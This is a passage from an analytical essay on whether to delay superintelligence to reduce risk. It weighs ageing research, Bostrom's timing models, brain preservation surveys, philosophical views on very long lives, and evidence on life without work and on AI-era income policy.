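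In October the company announced results for the first three patients. None had serious side effects, and two showed early signs of better vision in visual field tests, according to 凤凰网's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026). The independent safety committee has allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group. This is encouraging about safety, which is what a first trial is meant to test. The vision results are very weak evidence that the treatment works, because they vary from day to day and three patients are too few to rule out luck.

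Even a complete success would restore some sight without lengthening anyone's life. The same genes improved old mice's vision in earlier experiments, but *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* notes that there is still no clinical evidence that they can rejuvenate a whole person. The eye is small and partly closed off from the rest of the body, whereas treating every organ would multiply the risk of cancer, which is why *Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?* calls for long-term surveillance.

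OpenAI has worked on the same genes with Retro Biosciences, which Altman has funded. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that a small model specialised in proteins had redesigned two of the four proteins that Yamanaka's genes produce. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised the activity of genes typical of stem cells more than fiftyfold compared with the natural ones, and treated cells showed less DNA damage. These laboratory markers suggest a faster way to reprogramme cells, but the main difficulty in partial reprogramming is stopping the process in time.

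AI-designed drugs for particular diseases are further along. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day for 12 weeks could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

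Anthropic's biology programme has included tools for other people's research. Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, connects Anthropic's models to laboratory records and scientific databases. It helps with reading, planning and analysis, which are only part of what Amodei's virtual biologist would do.

The original reprogramming experiments used no AI, and the rest of this work used AI far short of superintelligence. This shows that research on ageing can progress without superintelligence, but not that it can progress fast enough to help someone who is 75 today.

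### Faster medicine without superintelligence

A safer alternative only has to keep people alive until a launch is safer, not give them 1,400 years of life. A treatment that gave a 75-year-old ten more good years would cover the whole 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's basic example.

Specialised AI for medicine is one way to look for such a treatment. A model that designs proteins doesn't have to be able to write persuasive speeches, run a company or improve its own code, so it would have little ability to take control. But someone could still use a model that designs medicines to design a poison or a virus.

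Amodei would reply that specialised tools are too weak. He admires AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". It can't identify an odd bacterial defence system as a possible tool for editing genes. If biology has too few people who make that kind of connection, it needs general intelligence, which better protein models can't replace.

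He may well be right about discovery, but his reply is weaker where the delay comes from experiments and trials, because a superintelligence would still have to wait for mice to grow old. Its advantage over specialised tools shrinks as testing takes up more of the time, and critics such as Teslo think testing takes up most of it. General AI models already in use fall between specialised tools and superintelligence. They can read papers and plan experiments under human supervision, and researchers could keep using them for biology while developers held off from building anything much more capable.

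Governments could also spend more on ageing research. Olshansky wants this, and some of Amodei's evidence supports it. Amodei says that lack of support from other scientists often delays important discoveries for years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. Funding more scientists whose colleagues ignore them would speed up biology even if nobody built a better AI. Money alone might not be enough, since Amodei also observes that small, scrappy projects often beat massively funded ones. But more funding carries no risk of human extinction from AI, and a government that later decided to build superintelligence would lose nothing by having tried it.

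The usual objection to extending lives without superintelligence is that it would be too slow. A drug usually takes ten years to develop, so research that starts now would help few people before the late 2030s. That delay is a serious problem for anyone who expects safe superintelligence within five years, but it matters much less to someone who thinks making it safe will take another 20.

### How a lower death rate changes the best launch date

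In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines how better medicine would affect his argument. In one version of his model, people's yearly death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available but before it is fully deployed. He otherwise expects that rate only after a successful launch. In this version, people would already have much longer lives, and superintelligence would mainly improve the quality of those lives.

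If better medicine lowers death rates, the best pause gets longer, but "not dramatically so" at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. In the model, people lose by waiting because they may die before the launch and because they care less about later benefits. The model's current death rate is 2.5 percent a year and discounting adds 3, for a total of 5.5. If almost nobody dies, the total is still about 3.1, because better medicine doesn't change the discount rate. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the total falls from 4 to about 1.6, a much larger proportional drop.

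The table applies this to the simpler model in which safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year. The risk starts at 50 percent, life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and extra years don't lose value.

| Discount rate | Best wait at the model's current death rate | Best wait if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 years | 14 years |
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 19 years |
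| 0% | 9.2 years | 47 years |

At 3 percent, Bostrom's own pauses lengthen less than this because he assumes that safety progress slows sharply after the first year or so with a working AGI. After that, waiting longer gains little, however safe the wait is. At 1.5 percent, the pauses lengthen most when the AI starts out so dangerous that a large risk remains after the early progress.

More modest medical advances would lengthen the best wait before launch by less. If new treatments raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the best wait in the basic model, without discounting, would rise from 9.4 years to about 11. If medicine had already made life as long as superintelligence could, and life after launch were no better than life before it, there would be no reason to launch.

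Confidence that treatments will arrive soon could be enough to justify a delay. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since the risk of dying during that time would be about the same as over nine or ten years now. A convincing result in a human ageing trial could therefore weaken the case for haste long before the treatment saved many lives.

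Bostrom thinks a sudden fall in the death rate just before superintelligence is unlikely, because new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. A rise seems more likely to him, because AI systems slightly weaker than AGI could help people make biological weapons or set off a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

He holds ordinary medicine to a stricter standard than superintelligence. In his basic model, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches, as if its treatments needed no trials and reached everyone at once. Those treatments might need fewer trials, but if slow testing rules out quick help from specialised AI, it should also delay help from superintelligence.

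### Preserving the brain until medicine improves

Some people will die before any of these treatments arrives, and a few have chosen brain preservation, also known as cryonics or biostasis. After a patient dies, a team uses chemicals, extreme cold or both to stop the brain from decaying, in the hope that future doctors can revive the person. That might mean repairing the body or building a whole brain emulation, a digital copy that works the same way as the original brain. Organisations have preserved several hundred people so far and revived none.

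Brain preservation depends on memory and personality being stored in the brain's structure, which can survive when its activity stops. Some evidence for this comes from heart operations, described in *Structural brain preservation*, in which surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity. The patients still have their long-term memories when they wake up. However, their brains are inactive only temporarily and aren't filled with chemicals that bind their proteins together, as preserved brains are.

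Supporters of preservation often quote two survey figures, 40 percent from neuroscientists and 25 percent from doctors. The 40 percent figure comes from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Their median estimate was 41 percent for the probability that a brain successfully preserved with the best existing method "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". It was 40 percent for the probability that such a brain could in theory allow an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory.

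Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so relatively few neuroscientists gave an answer near the median of about 40 percent. The researchers received responses from only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists they contacted. The median respondent expected the first human brain emulation around 2125, so a preserved patient might have to wait a century.

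The doctors' figure comes from *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties. The survey described a patient who had been preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and whose brain scans and biopsies showed an intact structure. The physicians estimated how likely it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind the patient's long-term memory and personality, so that revival might one day be technologically possible. Their median answer was 25.5 percent. Asked more generally about revival after preservation, 47 percent found it implausible and 28 percent plausible.

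Both questions assumed that the preservation had gone well, so neither figure is the chance that a preserved person will live again. Good preservation is far from certain, because teams can legally start only after death, when blood clots may already be forming. The person would also need an organisation that lasts for decades, a technology that nobody has invented, and someone willing to use it. Some people would also say that a digital copy of them would be somebody else. One of the three researchers, Emil Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in high numbers, though the published surveys include their exact wording and many of the unfavourable answers.

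Still, even a small chance of revival strengthens the case for waiting for a safer superintelligence. Suppose that everybody who died before the launch had a 25 percent chance of revival after a successful launch. If the risk of failure starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model would rise from 9.4 years to about 12.5. A 40 percent chance of revival would raise it to about 15 years. These assumptions are generous, because hardly anyone chooses preservation and the true chance is surely lower than the survey figures. Preservation also wouldn't help if a superintelligence killed everyone, since nobody would be left to revive the dead.

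People who are very confident about superintelligence have the least reason to dismiss preservation. If they believe superintelligence could make an 85-year-old young again, they should also give it some chance of repairing a well-preserved brain. Someone who finds such a repair absurd may have good reasons, but should ask whether those reasons also apply to reversing 85 years of aging.

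## Whether a very long life is good enough to gamble for

Extra centuries of life can justify a risk only if they would be worth living. Bostrom's basic model values a year at age 900 the same as a year at 40. Some philosophers think this is badly wrong, because a person who lived that long would have nothing left to live for.

### Boredom, or becoming someone else

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published "The Makropulos Case", an essay named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos takes an elixir of life at 42 and stays 42 for three hundred years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses the next dose and dies.

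Williams didn't think she was just unlucky. He thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. *Who Wants to Live Forever?* (Pollen, 2026) explains how Williams distinguished these from conditional desires, such as the desire for food or shelter, which matter only to someone who is going to stay alive anyway. A patient who wants painkillers has a conditional desire, and if she also wants to finish her novel, she has a categorical one.

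He presented this as a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could interest a woman like her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, at 900 she will have aims that she doesn't share at 42, so it is unclear why the 42-year-old should want that life for herself.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in a 1994 essay, "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (Polish translation: *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, 2016). He objects that Williams keeps asking for one activity that would stay absorbing for ever, when an endless life could mix friendship, love, art, sport and study, as good lives do now. Fischer also argues that since we think an ordinary life is worth living even if it contains long stretches of boredom or pain, we shouldn't require an endless life to be free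 of them.

Fischer's best-known point is that some pleasures exhaust themselves while others are repeatable. A man who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that he can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb anything again. But people who have just enjoyed good food, sex or music will want more later, though not right away. Fischer suspects that those who expect immortality to be boring are thinking only of the first kind of pleasure.

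Fischer is probably right that boredom isn't inevitable, but it is less clear that repeatable pleasures alone could make someone want to go on living. A person can enjoy dinner every evening and still not much mind whether there is another evening. Love and work seem more likely to give someone that desire. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) urges more caution about Fischer's view, partly because his idea that meaning belongs to a life as a whole is hard to combine with his idea that an immortal life would still be recognisably human.

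The other half of the dilemma, becoming someone else, is a matter of degree. A man of 70 may share few aims with the boy he was at 15, yet the boy had good reason to want to reach 70. Still, someone might reasonably care less about a distant, very different self. In Bostrom's model this would work like a discount rate. If a person's concern for their future self faded by 1 percent a year, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 percent to about 69 percent.

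### A long life that can end

Williams attacked a life that never ends, but the case for gambling on superintelligence requires only a long one. New Statesman (2019) describes an elixir whose effects can't be reversed, even by suicide, and asks whether the reader would take it. It seems wise to hesitate over such an elixir, but Elina could stop taking hers whenever she wanted, and she stopped when she grew tired of life.

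According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has objected that Williams's argument applies to a very long life as much as to an endless one. Elina was only 342. At the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, about four in five people would live another 300 years, so most people would have time to get as bored as she did. Nobody knows whether they would, because the only evidence is Elina, who is a character in a play.

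Suppose they all did and chose to die after 300 more years. The average gain from a successful launch would drop from 1,400 years to about 270. In the basic model, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 percent to 85 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch would rise from 9.4 years to 10.6. So Williams could be right about human nature and Bostrom's results still wouldn't change very much, as long as people were free to choose when to die.

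Pollen thinks the German philosopher Martin Heidegger raised a deeper problem than boredom in *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger held that our choices matter to us because we know we will die. A mother who gives up an ambition for her children can't get it back, but an immortal mother could pursue it later. This argument also has some force against a life of 1,400 years, because people could put off a great deal. But children would still grow up in about eighteen years, and a parent who missed those years couldn't have them again.

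### The case against accepting death

In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2005), Bostrom imagines a dragon that demands human lives, ten thousand a day at first and later a hundred thousand. People send it their elders, who are as healthy as the young. Over the centuries they come to treat the dragon as a fact of life, and the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. His adviser on morality tells a public meeting that it is a blessing that life is finite. A small boy says he wants his granny back. Engineers then spend twelve years building a missile, which kills the dragon, and the king is distraught that they didn't start sooner.

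The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that it made sense to accept ageing when nobody could do anything about it, but that the ideas that consoled people become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action" once somebody can. He took the adviser's phrases mostly word for word from real writers, and cites the bioethicist Leon Kass. He wants people to have more healthy years, and says extra years of sickness would be pointless.

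The fable is a good argument against the idea that dying at 80 must be good because it is natural. It doesn't answer Williams, because nobody in it has lived long enough to get bored.

The fable also supports haste less than the king's regret suggests. A week before the launch date, the scientist in charge tells him that the missile is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king tells her to go back and check everything again. Four years is about 209 weeks, so the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point. If a failed launch killed everyone instead of costing four years, a much smaller gain in safety would justify the delay.

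### Whether seventy years are enough

A person could agree that the dragon is bad and still think that about 70 years of life is enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is unfortunate, but living much longer adds little. The view resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which says that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. But if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, while the cup would still be full at about 70.

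Bostrom accepts that on this view the best date for superintelligence would be significantly later. There would be less to gain from very long lives, although better lives would still be worth having. A failed launch would also harm the young far more than the old, who have already had full lives.

How much this matters depends on how little the later years are worth. Suppose a 30-year-old who would otherwise die at 70 could instead live another 1,400 years on average. If each year after 70 is worth a tenth of an earlier one, the longer life is still worth about 175 ordinary years and would justify a risk of up to 77 percent. If each later year is worth a hundredth, the limit is about 25 percent. The longer life justifies some risk unless the later years are worth nothing.

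Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden. He sees no reason why another year should be worth less to people of 90 just because they were born long ago, if they had young bodies and their friends were still alive. He adds that even people who are old and ill today often want to go on living, and cites a study of hospital patients.

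*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) reports interviews with 414 patients at four American medical centres. The interviewers asked how much of a year each patient would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, patients thought a year in their present health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, and 69 percent would give up at most one month. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41 percent wouldn't give up any time at all. Yet fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. The relatives and others who might have to decide for them often misjudged how much time the patient would give up, and a fifth of them overestimated it by three months or more.

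The researchers left out patients in hospices and psychiatric wards, who might have answered differently, and 6 percent of those they interviewed would have given up nearly the whole year. A bigger limitation is that they asked patients to compare two ways of spending the same year. The full cup view is about whether a year at 84 is worth as much as a year at 40, and they did not ask about that or about the value of a year at 840. The study still makes it hard to tell very old people that they have had enough life.

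These patients' answers also raise a difficulty for Bostrom, because they imply that excellent health would make a year only about a quarter better. His later models assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, so most of that improvement would have to come from something other than health.

### What long lives might do to society

Longer lives could harm society even if they benefited each person. In Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), 51 percent of Americans surveyed thought lifespans of at least 120 years would be bad for society, and 41 percent thought they would be good.

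Musk's fear of a society "locked in place" is partly a fear of rulers who never die. Warburton notes in *Do cannibals go to heaven?* that a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants as a route to immortality. Ageing guarantees that every dictator's rule ends, but coups and revolts remove dictators too, and a cure for ageing would also keep their most capable opponents alive. The remaining worry is a rare dictator skilled enough at repression to hold a country for a thousand years. History offers little evidence about such a person, because no dictator has lived that long.

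Ideas might also change more slowly if professors and executives kept their jobs for centuries. Term limits could open up those jobs, though they wouldn't change the opinions of the people who had held them. Some of the stubbornness of old age may come from ageing brains. If so, a treatment that restored youth would reduce it, but nobody knows by how much.

Bostrom's general reply is that societies exist for the benefit of people, and saving people's lives is usually good for them. If everybody already lived to 1,000, nobody would suggest killing people at 80 to renew politics. This is a good reason not to withhold an existing cure, but a weaker reason to ignore the social harms when deciding how much danger to accept to get a cure.

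Unequal access is the objection that most directly affects the gamble. In Pew's survey, 79 percent said everyone who wants life-extending treatment should be able to get it, but 66 percent expected only the wealthy to have access. Governments could pay for the treatments, but if they didn't, most people would take the risk without getting the longer life.

Bostrom and the philosopher John Harris both suggest a simpler answer to overpopulation, which is to have fewer children instead of shorter lives. Many people seem to like that trade, at least up to a point. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons chose between imaginary worlds. In one choice, 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people who live to 100 over a world of 64 million who live to 75. The larger world contains 24 times as many years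 of life, so these respondents clearly weren't just adding up years, as the simplest models do. Support for longer lives began to fall once people were living to about 150, and at 200 years opinion was almost evenly split.

### How long people say they want to live

Survey results vary widely, mostly because people imagine different kinds of old age. Pew interviewed 2,012 American adults by phone in 2013 and asked whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no, though 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. Respondents' median ideal lifespan was 90. Pew deliberately left the wording vague about how healthy a typical 120-year-old would be.

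In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans online whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When respondents were promised a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, about 65 percent chose 85. When they were promised both, only 20 percent chose 85, and 42 percent wanted to live indefinitely.

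Some of that jump may come from the answer choices. Someone who wanted to live to 95 had to pick either 85 or 120, and the promise of health could easily have led them to pick 120. When the researchers repeated the survey with 1,500 people, 74 percent wanted to reach 120 or more with guaranteed health and 57 percent wanted to without it. This much smaller difference suggests that the effect is real but its size depends on the wording.

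When they aren't promised good health, people elsewhere also want fairly modest lifespans. *To Live or Die* reports that only 26 percent of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia wanted to reach 100. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 online survey of 1,500 Japanese people whose average desired lifespan was 77 years, less than they could expect to live. Those who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about illness, money and being alone. If superintelligence removed those worries, many might want to live longer.

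### What people would stake on it

These surveys asked people how long they wanted to live, but not what they would risk for it. Even small risks seem to put people off. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* describes a survey of 178 Dutch adults. They were happy to try exercise and supplements against ageing but reluctant to take metformin or rapamycin, two existing drugs that might slow it, perhaps partly because they worried about safety.

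Bostrom's example of a coin toss that either doubles a person's remaining years or kills them at once makes the difference clearer. He thinks few people would accept it, and that some would refuse even if they were also offered $10,000 or an extra year of life. Yet nearly all of them would take the additional years without the risk.

The risk a person would accept to double their remaining life also affects the risk they should accept for 1,400 years, which is 35 times the average remaining life, or a little over five doublings. The table assumes that each doubling raises the value of their remaining life by the same proportion, as in Bostrom's formula for the diminishing value of extra years.

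| Highest risk of immediate death they would accept for twice their remaining years | Highest risk they should accept for 35 times as many |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

The number Bostrom took from health economics corresponds to the second row. Someone in the last row also wants the 1,400 years, but should reject nearly every gamble that Bostrom's basic model would recommend.

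Such a person needn't be timid or confused. A mother who wants to see her daughter grow up would be risking the fulfilment of what Williams calls a categorical desire, mostly for the chance to satisfy desires she doesn't have yet and can't imagine. A man of 85 with a failing heart might reasonably take a much bigger risk, because he will soon lose what he cares about whether he gambles or not.

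## Freedom from work and the question of purpose

The hope of freedom from work combines three hopes: that people will have an income without a job, that nobody will have to do unpleasant work, and that everyone will have time for what matters to them. One can come without the others. A warehouse worker whose employer replaces her with a robot escapes an unpleasant job and gains free time but loses her income. A nurse whose hospital buys a machine to lift patients keeps her job and her pay but no longer hurts her back. A man who inherits a fortune has money and time but may still not know what to do with himself.

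Superintelligence could plausibly end unpleasant work, because that depends mostly on what machines can do. Whether people then have an income depends on who owns the machines and what governments decide. People would also still have to find something worth doing, and smarter machines may not help with that at all.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast of a life with little work is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Writing during a slump, he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher a century later, as long as there were no big wars and the population didn't grow much. Humanity would then have solved, or nearly solved, what he called the economic problem, the struggle to get enough to live on. He thought people would still need to do a little work to feel content,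 so he suggested sharing out whatever was left in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

Keynes was right about income, despite the Second World War. British income per head is now between four and five times what it was in 1930, and American income per head has grown rather more. Yet most full-time workers in both countries still work at least 35 hours a week.

Keynes gave one explanation. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he seems to have underestimated them. A family that wants a house near a good school has to outbid other families, who have also become richer, and it won't get the house by working 15 hours a week if the others work 40 to pay for it.

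A pay rise lets people afford more time off, but it also increases the wages they give up for each hour they take. Few workers can choose their hours anyway, since an employer who has to train and insure each person would rather have one employee for 40 hours than two for 20. And growth didn't benefit everyone equally. A worker whose hourly pay was only twice her grandmother's couldn't cut a 48-hour week to 15 without ending up poorer than her grandmother.

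People took a lot of extra free time, but mostly in large blocks such as holidays and retirement. A factory worker in 1930 might have started work at 15, worked 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, stopped at 68 and died at 70. Averaged over every week from his first job to his death, he worked about 44 hours a week. Someone today who starts at 20, works 37 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, retires at 65 and dies at 83 averages about 23. Keynes presumably expected people to retire too, so these averages don't make his forecast right, but they make it look much less foolish.

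Keynes thought people would choose to work less because they had enough. Superintelligence could instead replace workers, who would stop because nobody would pay them. Keynes called this "technological unemployment" and expected it to last only until the economy found new uses for labour. If AI can also do the new jobs, it might not be temporary.

Keynes wrote that no country could look forward to the age of leisure "without a dread", because people had been trained for too long to strive and not to enjoy. His evidence was his impression that most of the rich of his own day had "failed disastrously" to find a good use for their freedom. Researchers have since gathered better evidence.

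### What a job provides besides money

It is hard to find out whether people need work or only the wages, because those who lose a job usually lose both. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who have no legal right to work there. The researchers randomly assigned each block of the camps to one of three groups. The first group got a job that paid an average of 450 taka a week, about 5.30 dollars. The second got the same amount for answering a short weekly survey, and the third got 50 taka for the survey.

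The job was to walk around the block four times a day and tick pictures showing what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. After eight weeks, the researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and several other measures into one index. Work had raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash had raised it by 0.06, too little to rule out chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by nearly as much as the difference between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who hadn't.

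At the end, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. About three quarters of those would keep working rather than accept 200 taka for an easier activity.

The job took seven and a half hours a week, half of Keynes's fifteen, so the result fits his guess that a little work is enough for most people. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of working 40 hours a week in a warehouse. The refugees were also very poor, 78 percent of them had at least some depression, and they had hardly anything else to do. Hussam and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere.

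Similar evidence comes from a rich country, Austria. In the early 1930s the only factory in the village of Marienthal closed, and the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues recorded what happened to its workers. One woman, quoted by Hussam and colleagues, said she missed more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Ninety years later Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal, offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months.

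Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, education, health and similar traits. In each pair, one person chosen at random started work in December 2020 and the other four months later. By February, those who had started were more active, felt more recognised by others and were more satisfied with their lives. Their mental health and number of social contacts had not clearly changed. When the researchers compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns, the benefits largely persisted in later years.

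Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down. But the early starters' average income was 1,280 euros a month, compared with 888 for those still waiting, so some of the benefit must have come from the extra money. The first results also date from a pandemic winter, when unemployed people had unusually few places to go.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory that Altman founded (The 19th, 2024), studied the effects of giving people income without requiring them to work. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received 1,000 dollars a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received 50 dollars a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

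Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients who had a job or were looking for one was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients' wellbeing was higher in the first year and then fell back to the comparison group's level.

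This is a little discouraging for anyone who expects people to use free time to paint or study, but an hour or two a week isn't enough to learn to paint. The participants also knew the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a job would have been reckless. Many other American pilots have been smaller still. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. That is about $12,000 per person in total, which might pay for a few months off but not for a permanent end to work.

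*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 pilots by the Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income, concluded instead that cash strengthens employment. But the review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts, and some recipients would have found work anyway as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The OpenResearch comparison is more reliable because both groups lived through the same recovery.

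Lottery winners come closer to real freedom from work, since some of them never need to earn again. The economist Mikhail Golosov and his colleagues found that American winners' earnings fell by about 50 cents for every extra dollar of yearly income from the prize. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed players and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives 5 to 22 years after the draw, though the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. So large sums make people work less, with no sign that they regret it. But Vivalt and colleagues note that people who play the lottery may be richer and fonder of risk than those a guaranteed income is meant to help, and few winners stop working entirely.

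### Free time when everyone else is busy

The people in the American, Austrian and Swedish studies lived in societies where most adults had to work, which could make life without work seem worse or better than it would if nobody needed a job. Few of the Rohingya refugees had work, but they were poor and had fled their homes, so their free time was very different from a life of leisure.

Unemployment carries a stigma that might disappear if everyone was out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they reached retirement age and were no longer expected to have a job, although their daily lives hardly changed. Free time is also better when friends are free too. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that Americans without jobs enjoyed weekends more than weekdays, by almost as much as workers did, even though they had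 no work to rest from.

However, a refugee who ticks boxes for an aid organisation, or a gardener who looks after a village park, is doing work that somebody wants done. The researchers told the refugees that better data would help aid groups serve the camps. Nobody knows whether the job would have helped them as much if they had known that a camera could do it better. The strongest clue to why the work helped is that workers felt more valuable to their families, which suggests that being useful was an important part of the benefit.

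Most people in Marienthal also had no job after the factory closed, and their experience isn't encouraging. Jahoda's team found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. But they were poor and frightened about the future. Nobody has run the much fairer test of a village with no work and a comfortable income for everybody.

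### Who owns the robots

When a machine takes over a worker's job, her employer no longer has to pay her, so she is freed from having to work only if she gets an income from somewhere else. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots" as machines produce more of the value.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then doubles the total to 200, but the workers' share falls to a fifth. Workers now earn 40, a third less than before, while owners get 160.

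Taxes wouldn't automatically make up the difference, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits and investments. If the rates are 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on income from capital, revenue in the example rises from 24 to 36. Even if the government gave workers all of the extra 12, that money wouldn't replace the 20 they had lost. In its June framework on jobs, Anthropic (2026) warned that the tax system would collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as people needed more support.

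On paper, raising the tax on capital from 15 to 20 percent would bring in the missing 8 units. To double the workers' income along with the economy, the tax would have to rise to nearly 58 percent, and the owners' income after tax would still double, from 34 to 68. Everyone could be much better off, so the difficulty is political.

Securing an income for people without work may also get harder with time. Workers have won higher wages and shorter hours partly because they could strike, but a strike doesn't hurt an employer whose machines can do the work. People would still have votes, but a government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have to listen to those companies too. A later government could also cut or end a basic income, so people who live on one would be safer if they also owned assets.

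### What the developers propose

Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, payments to people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax credits for firms that keep their staff and move them into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help with basic needs, rules that slow the loss of jobs |
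| Above any past peak | Income support for years, new taxes on capital or AI use, possibly a basic income or a national wealth fund |

Anthropic acknowledges a conflict between these ideas. A tax credit for keeping staff helps if the disruption is temporary, but if most jobs are never coming back, it ties income more closely to employment when society needs to loosen that tie. The company doesn't yet endorse particular policies for the worst case.

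OpenAI published its own suggestions in April in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. Of these, only the shorter week would give free time to people who still have jobs. Some critics told Fortune (2026) that the proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

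Giving every American adult the 1,000 dollars a month that OpenResearch paid would be expensive but conceivable. It would cost about 3 trillion dollars a year, which is roughly a tenth of the country's output, or a twentieth if AI doubled output. A wealth fund that paid the same amount from a 4 percent return would need about 78 trillion dollars, or two and a half years' output, so it would have to start long before people depended on it. Company donations can't cover these payments. Anthropic's commitment of 200 million dollars, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, comes to less than a dollar per American adult.

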